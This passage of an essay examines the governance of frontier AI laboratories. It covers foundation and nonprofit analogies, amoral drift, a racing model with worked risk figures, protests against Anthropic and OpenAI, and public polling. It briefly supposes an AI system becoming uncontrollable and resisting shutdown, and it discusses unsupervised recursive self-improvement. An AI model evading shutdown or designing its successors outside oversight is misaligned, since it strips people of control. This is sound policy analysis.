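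Campaigners cared whether directors had to rank the mission first or could balance it against other interests, because a director who balances can decide that a gain of 1,000 outweighs a harm of 80. If the mission ranks first, the size of the gain doesn't matter. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the attorneys general ranks the mission first only in decisions about safety and security. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where a company's commercial interest may also conflict with the public's.

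### Hospitals and nursing homes

Health care is the best place to test contract failure, because nonprofit and for-profit providers work side by side. The economist Burton Weisbrod compared nursing homes in a 1988 book. Glaeser and Shleifer report that the for-profit homes in his comparison evidently gave residents more sedatives, which are a cheap way to keep patients quiet. The theory predicts almost exactly this, because visiting relatives can't easily tell whether a resident is contented or sedated.

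The evidence on hospitals is less favorable to nonprofits. Comparative studies, including one by Edward Norton and Douglas Staiger in 1994, had trouble finding any difference in observable quality between nonprofit and for-profit hospitals. Glaeser and Shleifer answer that the difference should lie in the kinds of quality that are hardest to observe, since a contract could cover the rest. That's a fair point, but it makes the theory hard to refute. Mark Duggan found in 2000 that nonprofit hospitals in California saved their windfalls from higher government payments instead of spending them, so the extra money did not automatically lead to more care. A prudent charity might do this, but so might managers who want large reserves.

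Nonprofit status isn't permanent, as the number of hospitals that have given it up also shows. Many converted when insurers squeezed their revenue. Kevin Hassett and Glenn Hubbard found in 2000 that hospitals which spent a high share of revenue on wages were less likely to convert, perhaps because the staff had more to lose. OpenAI changed its form while its revenue was growing rapidly, so financial pressure can apparently lead a nonprofit to change whether its revenue is squeezed or growing.

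Hassett and Hubbard's result fits a wider pattern, in which the staff of a nonprofit come to run it for themselves. Glaeser (2002), in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, found significant signs of capture by elite workers in hospitals, museums, universities and the church. He thought these organisations still performed their basic missions reasonably well, probably because they had to compete. AI laboratories have elite workers too, but competition is unlikely to protect their missions in the same way, because a laboratory that skimps on safety tests may gain customers by releasing its model sooner, whereas a hospital that neglects patients may lose them to another hospital.

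### Foundation-owned firms

Hospitals are small compared with a frontier AI laboratory, but foundations in northern Europe control much larger companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Hwang and Lund cite estimates that about 1,400 such foundations account for 5–10% of Denmark's economic activity, more than 70% of its stock market value and roughly half of its research and development. They also cite Steen Thomsen and Hansmann's finding that foundation-owned companies perform as well as investor-owned ones.

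This is good evidence that a company can prosper for a long time without answering mainly to investors, but not that foundations make companies give up profit. The Carlsberg Foundation spends its dividends on scientific research, so it can fund more research when Carlsberg earns more. Founders may also hand over companies that are already doing well, in which case the foundation deserves only part of the credit for their success.

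Like Carlsberg's foundation, the OpenAI Foundation now grows wealthier as its company's value rises. It also holds a warrant for additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards the Foundation for favouring speed when the public might need caution.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, reports that some separation between a foundation's directors and the company's managers helps keep profit motives from taking over. It also reports that foundation-controlled companies flourish when the foundation's directors think of themselves as virtual owners. OpenAI does poorly on separation, since all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board after the restructuring. Anthropic keeps its trustees separate, but according to the chapter, people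 on one-year terms are unlikely to come to feel like owners.

The need for capital also makes the Danish experience hard to apply to AI. A brewer can grow slowly on its own earnings, while an AI company that needs hundreds of billions of dollars has to keep persuading outsiders to invest. Special voting shares let the company sell most of its economic value without selling control, but investors may stop buying if the people in control refuse too much profitable work.

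### Public benefit corporations and Ben & Jerry's

Public benefit corporations (PBCs) provide much weaker evidence. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes very little public litigation over PBCs' stated purposes. That might be because directors behave well, or only because so few people can sue them. Some scholars consider the form nearly redundant, because courts already defer to the directors of ordinary companies. Nothing in this record suggests that becoming a PBC changes the mind of a director who doesn't care about the public.

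Ben & Jerry's is a closer precedent for the AI companies. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) says that the two sides settled their conflicts in private for about two decades. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew the Israeli licensee's licence.

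The directors tried to stop the ice cream sales because they considered them contrary to their mission. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by several US states followed, and Unilever lost billions in market value. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

Fried and Reiter think people worry too much about mission guardians who do too little and overlook the danger of those who do too much. They count OpenAI's 2023 board among the latter because it dismissed Altman, nearly destroyed the company and then lost its seats. They prefer Anthropic's arrangement because investors can remove the guardians. But they found only three companies with guardians of this kind, which is very few to generalise from, and nobody outside Ben & Jerry's knows what its directors achieved in the twenty quiet years.

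### Drift, and what might slow it

The most developed objection to relying on structure is that commercial pressure will weaken it. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called this "amoral drift" in 2017. Their argument concerns listed companies whose shareholders have consciences. Suppose a share in a clean company is worth 100, and a bidder who plans to pollute offers 110. A shareholder who would give up 30 to prevent the pollution would refuse the offer if his decision settled the matter. But he has perhaps a one in 10,000 chance of settling it, so he weighs the pollution at only 0.003 against the bidder's premium of 10, and he and the other shareholders sell. Managers who want to keep their jobs anticipate such a takeover and pollute before it happens.

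Hart and Zingales suggested remedies that take power away from ordinary shareholders, such as unequal voting rights and boards like those of charitable foundations. OpenAI and Anthropic adopted versions of these, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that they were guarding against the wrong people. By paying staff and technology suppliers partly in equity, both companies created what the chapter calls "superstakeholders", who want profit as much as shareholders do and can't be replaced.

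In terms of Glaeser and Shleifer's model, OpenAI had weakened its directors' financial incentives but left those of almost everyone else at full strength. In February 2024, its employees were able to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Microsoft supplied the computing power, and Altman had said in 2023 that OpenAI's work would be practically paralysed if Microsoft cut it off. When the board dismissed him that November, about 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The chapter's account of their motives is, as it acknowledges, speculation, and some may simply have thought the board was wrong.

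Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, had already applied the idea of drift to AI companies in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), which drew its lessons from the same dispute. Matteo Gatti's review for Jotwell (2024) sets out two of Tallarita's arguments. The first is that a competitor can hire away a constrained company's people and have them work without the constraints, which amounts to buying the company without paying its shareholders. The second is that if a company wrote a perfect ban on putting profit first, investors would prefer a rival with vaguer rules.

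Events since 2023 partly support him. Investors have put enormous sums into both OpenAI and Anthropic despite their structures, so a public mission evidently doesn't deter them. But during that time OpenAI removed its cap on investors' profits, and Anthropic gave its stockholders a way to override the trust, so investors seem willing to accept a constraint when they can see a way to remove or override it.

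His point about hiring can support either side, because researchers can leave a company that has drifted from its mission as well as one whose board is holding it back. Hwang and Lund say that concern about safety led Anthropic's founders to leave OpenAI. They also answer the drift thesis more generally, arguing that a sincere and specific purpose can direct managers, motivate employees and give outsiders a standard to hold them to, and so serve some of the functions that shareholders serve elsewhere. That would help explain why so many nonprofit businesses survive. But it works only while employees and the board understand the purpose in the same way, and at OpenAI in 2023 most of the staff sided with Altman against the board.

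*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* also considers giving employees more shares if the company meets its safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. Such awards usually run for three years, but some dangers may take far longer to appear, and someone trustworthy would have to measure the company's safety. The chapter also discusses low-interest loans that convert into shares if the founders abandon the mission. A company could use that money to pay staff in cash, but there may not be enough lenders willing to accept low returns.

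Tallarita would rather make safety profitable than try to suppress the profit motive. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) quotes him conceding that a watertight structure might be possible, although "no corporate planner has come up with one". He also wants directors who see the risks differently from the people building the technology, and mechanisms that give those directors reasons to pursue the social goal, because independence alone won't motivate them to do so.

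The fate of OpenAI's December 2024 plan is the strongest evidence that legal structure can matter even as a company drifts from its mission. The plan would have ended the charity's control of the business. An ordinary company could have made that change without asking any attorney general, but OpenAI was still legally a charity, so two of them could demand revisions. The charity therefore kept the power to appoint the company's directors and to stop a release on safety grounds. Not For Private Gain calls the result still contrary to the mission, but a substantial improvement on the original proposal.

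Tallarita's last objection would apply even to a structure that never drifted from its mission. Corporate governance deals with unforeseen events by giving someone the right to decide what to do when they happen. If an AI system became uncontrollable, a board might have the right to shut it down but be unable to do so. Legal structure can therefore help only with earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model, how long to test it and whether to release it.

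## The case that founder-backed laboratories increased the danger

Some of the harshest critics of OpenAI and Anthropic agree with the founders that advanced AI could kill everyone. They think well-meaning people made this more likely by starting laboratories to build it. Better charters and boards wouldn't satisfy these critics, because they think the harm came from adding another serious competitor.

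### Objections to OpenAI's launch

TIME describes Eliezer Yudkowsky as one of the founders of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their creators want. In 2021 he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI's launch had trashed humanity's chances of survival and blown up a "nascent spirit of cooperation" among people working on AI. *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, a LessWrong discussion of his remarks, quotes his judgment that the net impact of the life of everyone involved in the launch was their share of its harm, "plus a rounding error".

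In a later remark collected on the quotation site Quotewise, he calls OpenAI "basically the worst possible way of doing anything" about AI risk. He thought the founders were worrying about which elite would get AI when nobody knew how to build it safely.

His claim about cooperation is hard to check. People in the LessWrong discussion asked what the cooperation had involved, and one doubted that it would have lasted even without OpenAI. Some of it survived, since researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published joint work in 2017 on training AI systems from human feedback.

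*Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which Scott Alexander published on his blog Slate Star Codex six days after OpenAI's launch, made a more detailed case. Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't test his. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because testing takes time. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes his discoveries, as OpenAI then planned to do, Dr. Amoral can download them, skip the tests and finish first.

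This argument depends on AI being hard to control and possibly improving very suddenly. Alexander accepted that if progress were slow and control easy, spreading AI widely would make sense. He also questioned OpenAI's fear of a monopoly, arguing that a government would probably act against a company that became a quarter as powerful as itself. A company could escape that only if its AI improved too fast for the government to respond, and in that case publishing the research would be especially dangerous.

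In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard answered that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing. If so, a careless person with the plans would still lack the machines. Hibbard has been largely right about the cost of training, and OpenAI stopped publishing its strongest models within a few years. Alexander's worry about openness therefore applies better to OpenAI in 2015 than to the company it became.

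The worry about competition has held up better. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an essay from the same circle of forums, argued that a credible close competitor made DeepMind more dangerous than it would have been on its own.

### How distrust led from one laboratory to the next

DeepMind had few rivals to distrust when it started in 2010. Its founders wanted to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve other problems. One of them, Shane Legg, called AI his number one risk for the century in 2011. Musk said he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on the technology rather than to make money.

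By 2015, after Google had bought DeepMind, Musk was backing a competitor, OpenAI. In a February 2016 email that OpenAI later published, he told his co-founders that the probability of DeepMind "creating a deep mind increases every year". The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* reports that Musk told The Economist in July 2026 he had wanted to offset Google's near-total grip on AI.

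Anthropic's founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020. Dario Amodei has said that his group believed strongly in making models larger and doing safety work alongside, and that pursuing their own vision was more productive than arguing with someone else's. Musk told The Economist that the founders had lost trust in Altman's leadership, but he was in a legal fight with Altman at the time, which makes him an unreliable source on this.

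Musk started xAI in 2023 after complaining that OpenAI had become a closed, profit-seeking company effectively controlled by Microsoft and was training its chatbot to be politically correct. He proposed a "maximum truth-seeking" AI, which he thought would be unlikely to wipe out humans because it would find them interesting. When news of his plan broke, thezvi contrasted it in *AI #2* with China's restrictions on chatbots, which he hoped would keep the race from intensifying.

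More has to be inferred about Sutskever's reasons for founding Safe Superintelligence in 2024. In its launch statement, the company promised that its only product would be a safe superintelligence and that its work would be protected from short-term commercial pressure, but it did not attack OpenAI. However, thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, relays a New Yorker report that Sutskever had earlier assembled seventy pages of Slack messages to show why Altman and Brockman should not run OpenAI.

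Distrust of an existing laboratory is therefore explicit at OpenAI and xAI, likely at Anthropic, and a reasonable guess at Safe Superintelligence. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) argues that the reasons for founding these laboratories now prevent them from stopping. Someone who started a company because the leading laboratory seemed untrustworthy will find it hard to stop while that laboratory continues.

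### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this situation mathematically. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

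A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the follower must drop its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and can then expect a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it holds back, the leader wins, and the follower can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

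*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses as much safety as it can have without provoking the follower. That level is Δ/*e*, capped at 1, which matches the result Armstrong and colleagues give.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40%. The follower's expected payoff is 0.3 whether or not it overtakes. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.8, the follower could win with a level just under 0.5. Its expected payoff would then be just under 0.5, compared with 0.4 from holding back, so it would overtake and the chance of disaster would rise to about 50%. In this model, a leader who becomes more careful alone can make everyone less safe. This is roughly why Anthropic wants slowdowns to cover the whole industry.

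Now suppose a friendlier laboratory replaces the follower. It is closer behind, so the lead falls to 0.15, but its enmity is only 0.25. Dividing one by the other gives 0.6 again, and the risk stays at 40%. The outcome depends on which of the two falls more:

- If the lead falls to 0.15 and enmity only to 0.4, safety drops to 0.375 and the risk rises to about 63%.
- If enmity falls to 0.25 and the lead only to 0.2, safety rises to 0.8 and the risk drops to 20%.

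Founders who say they make the race safer are in effect claiming that they reduce enmity between competitors more than they reduce the front-runner's lead. Their critics think they reduce the lead more.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has the same enmity, but the derivation above uses only the follower's, so the founders' motives matter. Musk and his co-founders entered the race behind DeepMind because they feared its success, so they reduced its lead and added a follower with high enmity. OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop and assist a careful rival was the natural remedy, since a follower that would keep such a promise has almost no enmity. This makes Altman's omission of the promise from his 2026 principles look worse.

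Armstrong and colleagues also examine races with more teams and with different assumptions about what the teams know. The table applies their formulas to teams with an enmity of 0.5. It assumes that capabilities are spread evenly over a range of 1, so the most a team could gain by dropping all precautions equals the largest possible gap in capability.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster with two teams | Risk of disaster with five teams |
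|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every row of the table. The exception is when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. For example, if the range of capability is 5 instead of 1, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

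A race is always safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. This result concerns knowledge of capabilities, not of precautions, so it doesn't count directly against letting outsiders inspect laboratories. But inspections could still reveal how close the race is, and so could having laboratories examine each other's models before release, as Musk proposed.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out unequal enmities, uncertainty about who is ahead or how safe anyone is, and how a race develops over time. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, one participant wanted to add a government regulator, and another thought developers would need some safety just to make products that work. The model also doesn't let one team's safety research help another, which is one of the main benefits founders claim. It does not account for when advanced AI arrives,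 so a laboratory that brought it forward by five years without changing the lead or the enmity would leave the calculated risk the same, although many critics care most about the lost time.

### The effects of Musk and Altman

Musk's early investment in DeepMind probably changed little, because Peter Thiel's fund and other investors were also backing the company. His $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute in January 2015 is more likely to have made a difference, because very few donors were funding AI safety research then. The institute used the money to support dozens of research projects.

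Musk's part in founding OpenAI almost certainly mattered more than either. Altman had proposed the laboratory to him and might have gone ahead without him, but Musk brought money, publicity and help with recruiting. According to The News International, he now thinks that founding OpenAI, followed by Anthropic's split from it, sped up the race he had hoped to slow. His view carries some weight because he is criticising his own decision, but it also flatters him a little by treating his choices as the origin of everything that followed. xAI became another rich competitor in 2023, though it has mostly trailed OpenAI and Anthropic.

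Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky himself had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, because he had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind get funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. If he was right, warning people about a technology can also speed it up, and it becomes much harder to single out the founders for blame.

In Altman's case, the best evidence is what followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google's management reportedly declared a "code red" within weeks. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in early February and opened it to the public in March. Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, but it also released Claude in March 2023. Both companies had been holding back chatbots, and both released them within four months of ChatGPT's release.

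Both companies already had the technology, so ChatGPT affected when they released it more than what they could build. It also drew a lot of investment into the field, which probably made later models arrive sooner. But other companies were close to releasing something similar, and a comparable boom might have started a year or so later without it.

In an email to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, which Willison (2026) quotes from the trial evidence, Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". He thought this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. In terms of the racing model, he was trying to reduce the number of teams by moving faster himself, but ChatGPT later made it easier for new efforts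 to get funding.

Published verdicts on either man's overall effect are mostly qualitative. Yudkowsky's is extreme but includes no calculation. The headline of Garcia (2026), in *Elon Musk on AI*, gives Musk's odds that "we all die" as one in five, but that is a guess about the total danger and doesn't isolate his contribution.

Estimating OpenAI's net effect on risk would require at least three figures: how much sooner advanced AI will arrive because of OpenAI, how much risk each lost year adds, and how much risk OpenAI's safety work removes. Suppose advanced AI will arrive two years sooner, each lost year adds one percentage point of risk, and the safety work removes three points. OpenAI has then reduced the risk by one point. If each lost year adds two points instead, OpenAI has increased the risk by one point. Nobody has measured any of the three figures, and fairly small disagreements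 about them change whether OpenAI has increased or reduced the risk.

### Whether large companies would have done it anyway

The founders' best reply is that Google and others would have built ever-larger models without them. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Google also had its own AI chips and far more money than OpenAI, and had shown a conversational model called LaMDA by 2021. In *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, one participant suggests it may even have been lucky that OpenAI built GPT-3 before DeepMind did, because DeepMind's greater resources would have left less time between the first glimpse of advanced AI and its arrival.

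A critic in the same discussion concedes much of this but thinks OpenAI made it happen sooner. There were now two leading laboratories to coordinate instead of one. OpenAI's publications had shown that larger models predictably work better, which attracted investment and new competitors. They had also encouraged people to expect laboratories to publish their work, which would make it harder for a careful laboratory to keep a dangerous discovery to itself.

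Founders can also point to the people they trained and employed. METR's founder came from OpenAI, as did Paul Christiano, whose work on human feedback became a standard way to make models behave as their developers intend. The same critic answers that OpenAI's safety researchers could probably have found jobs at DeepMind. That may have been true of the most prominent ones, but OpenAI and Anthropic created far more positions than DeepMind alone would have offered. But training from human feedback helped make ChatGPT pleasant enough to become a mass product, so the safety research also contributed to the boom.

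The reply refutes the claim that these founders created the race, but they may still have sped it up. That matters a great deal if extra time to study current models is as valuable as Amodei says. His view that researchers could learn little from earlier models is a better defense of OpenAI's early work than of racing now.

### The campaign to make the laboratories stop

People who want to pause AI development care more about who could stop the race than about who started it. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, founder of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices. *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices* (Thubron, 2025) reports that Reichstadter left a letter asking Amodei to stop developing frontier AI and do everything in his power to stop "the race that he's participating in". UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) says that Reichstadter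 fasted for 30 days and that Anthropic did not respond.

Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher who fasted outside DeepMind's London office that month, made a request that was easier to grant. He asked Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to say that it would release no more frontier models if the other leading laboratories also stopped. A founder who builds only because others would do it anyway has little reason to refuse, because the promise requires no change until everyone else stops too. According to UnHerd, DeepMind did not respond either.

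Trazzi then organised marches in San Francisco. At one of them, Futurism quotes him as saying that the laboratories' own chief executives call the risk real. The campaigners think anyone who believes this should stop, whereas the founders treat it as the reason to be first. In September 2026, marchers asked staff at OpenAI and Anthropic to quit and push for international limits, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026).

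Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November drew more than 100 protesters in San Francisco. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* reports that they included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. The protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. "At this point, the companies are the problem," Coxon said. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, feared that the listing would put more pressure on Anthropic to keep its lead. David Krueger, of the nonprofit Evitable, said that some Anthropic employees had "really drunk the Kool-Aid".

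Krueger's remark points to a harm that the racing model omits. A laboratory with a good reputation can recruit conscientious researchers who would refuse to work for a careless one, and their work speeds up frontier AI development. If they would have worked on AI elsewhere, though, little changes, and they may do more safety research at this laboratory.

KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* reports that later that day members of Stop AI blocked the entrance and police arrested four of them. The protesters' demands differed. Stop AI seeks a permanent ban on AGI, while Africanews' *US* (2026) quotes a chant that superintelligence "is not a race, build it at a human pace". Outside the Nasdaq in New York, people worried at least as much about jobs, pensions and the power of the rich. Common Dreams' *‘Stop the Tech Oligarchs’* quotes an organiser as saying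 that calling a company a public benefit corporation "doesn’t make the pressure to deliver profits disappear".

Anthropic agrees with the campaigners on some points, but its plans conflict with their demands. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), which is sceptical of a pause, quotes a June statement in which the company said that effectively slowing AI down "would likely be a good thing" if it were possible. Yet in thezvi's reading of the prospectus, recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic also says in the prospectus that letting AI systems design their successors unsupervised would be unsafe. It is therefore promising to supervise this work, while the protesters want nobody to do it.

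After the listing, another activist, Elliot Callender, began a hunger strike at the same offices. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* reports that he thinks Anthropic should give up recursive self-improvement even if somebody else would carry on, and put all its money into lobbying for a treaty between two countries. Tom's Hardware doubts that such a treaty could work, because training a model needs only a data centre with the right chips and is hard to detect from outside.

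If Anthropic stopped alone and no treaty followed, OpenAI would lose its closest rival. The racing model implies that OpenAI could then take more precautions without falling behind, since its lead over the next team would be larger, but the founders fear that it wouldn't take them.

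## The case that private benefactors have no right to decide

In June 2015, Altman suggested that five people should decide what counted as the good of the world, and all five on his list were rich men from the technology industry. OpenAI never set up that panel, but a small number of founders, donors and directors have made comparable decisions since. The democratic objection is that they are not entitled to make these decisions, even if they make them well.

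The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that a servant with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind whenever he liked. On this view, the public needs some way to make a laboratory's leaders treat it well, even if they already do.

Founders can answer that carmakers also affect strangers without being elected. But carmakers follow safety laws that legislatures wrote, and a bad car can't harm everyone at once. Founders themselves claim that AI might transform every economy or kill everybody, and if they are right, whether to build it is hardly an ordinary business decision.

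### Large gifts as an exercise of power

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, argued in *Just Giving* (2018) that large-scale philanthropy is an exercise of power and, like any other, needs to be justified. A foundation has no customers who can leave and no voters who can remove its trustees. Its founder can fix its purpose forever, and taxpayers subsidise it through donors' tax deductions.

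Reich describes how John D. Rockefeller began asking Congress in 1910 for a federal charter for his foundation. To win over critics, his side offered to cap its assets, limit its lifespan and let a group of public officials and university presidents veto its trustees. Congress still refused, and New York State chartered the foundation in 1913 without those limits. The OpenAI Foundation, which is far richer, also has none of these limits, though two attorneys general imposed other conditions in 2025.

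Reich would keep foundations because he thinks they can pay for long, uncertain experiments that companies and elected governments avoid, after which the public can adopt what works. This is a decent defence of OpenAI in 2016, when it was a small laboratory that published its research. But it hardly justifies releasing a product to hundreds of millions of people before any legislature has considered it, because the public can't easily reject the results.

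### The founders' ideas and their mission

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher, object to the beliefs that motivate wealthy funders of AI. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they group seven movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and trace them to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that wealthy followers of these movements made AGI a goal because they expected it to create a utopia, while other people suffer the harms of pursuing it.

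Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can properly test the safety of a system that is supposed to do anything, because engineers test things like bridges and medical devices against a defined use, and such a system has none. They would rather see narrow systems built for stated tasks.

The engineering argument is better than the historical one, because an idea can have ugly origins and still be true, and because people in the seven movements disagree bitterly about AI. Many people who want Anthropic to stop share its founders' intellectual background. But Gebru and Torres don't need the history to show that a small group with unusual views about the distant future has directed a great deal of money.

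In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao accepts that OpenAI's mission may have begun sincerely but argues that it became a formula for concentrating power. In her account, the mission attracts talented people to a grand ambition, leaders use it to justify amassing capital and brushing aside regulation and dissent, and it is vague enough for them to reinterpret as they need. She compares the AI companies to empires, which also took resources and labour from others in the name of progress.

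OpenAI's filings give some support to the charge of vagueness. A scholar of nonprofit accountability, writing for The Conversation in February 2026, compared the mission statements on its tax forms. For 2022 and 2023, OpenAI said it would build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". For 2024, it said only that it would ensure AGI "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI had used much the same wording in its 2018 Charter, so the change is less sudden than it looks, but a director could defend a much wider range of decisions under the newer statement.

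### What organised critics asked for

Californian charities and labour groups achieved more in practice than the theorists. In April 2025 about 60 of them, led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, asked the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to block OpenAI's plan to remove its business from the charity's control, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025).

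The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) argued that a California charity legally holds everything it owns in trust for its stated purpose. It said that a tax exemption had helped OpenAI "leap over its competitors", and that investors were now collecting the reward. The petition asked for a full accounting of the charity's assets. It also asked for a valuation that included the charity's right to control the company and was no lower than the $97.4 billion that Musk and other investors had bid. All of the assets would then go to charities with no ties to OpenAI.

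The petitioners had a precedent in Health Net, a nonprofit health insurer. When it became a for-profit company in 1992, regulators made it transfer 80% of its equity to a separate foundation, according to The Conversation. OpenAI told Attorney General Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petitioners had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. By then it had agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. The coalition, which now calls itself EyesOnOpenAI, says it was one of the driving forces behind that reversal. It probably helped, but Musk's lawsuit and other campaigners were pressing OpenAI at the same time.

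Fred Blackwell, who runs the San Francisco Foundation, still wanted the assets moved to an independent public trust, according to the foundation's *News Round-Up*. In May 2026, EyesOnOpenAI (2026) asked Bonta to reopen his agreement with OpenAI, citing evidence from the Musk trial. It wanted an independent valuation before the company's planned stock market listing and a review of whether the OpenAI Foundation's board can really oversee the business.

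An independent charity's trustees would also be unelected, so the coalition's plan deals with investors' influence better than with private power in general. Of the people involved, only Bonta had to win a statewide vote to keep his office.

In April 2025 OpenAI convened a commission of five, including the labour leader Dolores Huerta, to advise its nonprofit. The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) spent three months consulting more than 500 people and 100 organisations. It made ten recommendations, among them a board whose highest loyalty is to the public mission, guaranteed funding from the business, continued oversight by the attorneys general, and an emergency fund for community groups. It also called for formal channels for public dissent, term limits for staff who award grants, and a written promise that the nonprofit's executives would remain human.

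None of this was binding on OpenAI. In a statement on the report, OpenAI's board thanked the commission and promised to keep listening, but did not adopt any recommendation by name. Some of what the commission and the coalition wanted happened anyway, often because the attorneys general insisted on it.

| Request | Who asked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the business from leaving the charity's control | Coalition | OpenAI dropped that plan in May 2025 |
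| Move the assets to independent charities | Coalition | Refused; the Foundation kept its stake and nearly all its directors also sit on the company's board |
| Value the assets at $97.4 billion or more | Coalition | OpenAI put the Foundation's stake at $130 billion in October 2025 |
| Continued oversight by the attorneys general | Commission | Part of the October 2025 agreements |
| Regular public reports on the mission | Commission | The same agreements require one from the company every year |
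| Emergency fund for community groups | Commission | No fund of that name; $40.5 million in community grants in December 2025 |
| Formal public influence over decisions | Commission | A general promise to listen |

The valuation and the grant amount come from WTOP News, and the reporting requirement comes from a review by Not For Private Gain (2026). The coalition exceeded its minimum in dollars, but the Foundation's 26% is far below Health Net's 80%.

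The commission heard repeated complaints that organisations consult the public only after they have decided. While the commission gathered ideas about philanthropy, OpenAI was still negotiating with regulators and investors over who would control the company. The commission also consulted only Americans about OpenAI's mission, which refers to all of humanity, though it acknowledged in its report that AI is a global force.

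### What Americans told pollsters

The polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June 2026, with a margin of error of 2.8 points (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). Asked for their "general view on AI safety disputes between the government and AI companies", 49% thought the government should generally have the final say, 16% chose the companies and 35% were unsure. Asked about the rules AI companies have proposed for their own industry, 43% thought they were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public.

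Other polls had similar results. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that 86% support independent safety standards even if these slow development. In a May poll of 2,064 adults by CBS News (2026), 78% said AI companies and developers are trying to encourage AI's use to give themselves more power. But 71% said the aims included making scientific and medical advances, so most people don't think the motives are purely selfish.

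These results make it hard to claim that the public has quietly consented to the founders' role, but they don't show that people have settled on an alternative. When Verasight asked respondents whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge if a model was safe, 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation.

### Law, public laboratories, shares and assemblies

Binding law is the most conventional alternative. Companies would keep building AI, but legislators would decide which risks are acceptable. In Verasight's poll, 80% of respondents supported giving the federal government authority to block the release of a risky system.

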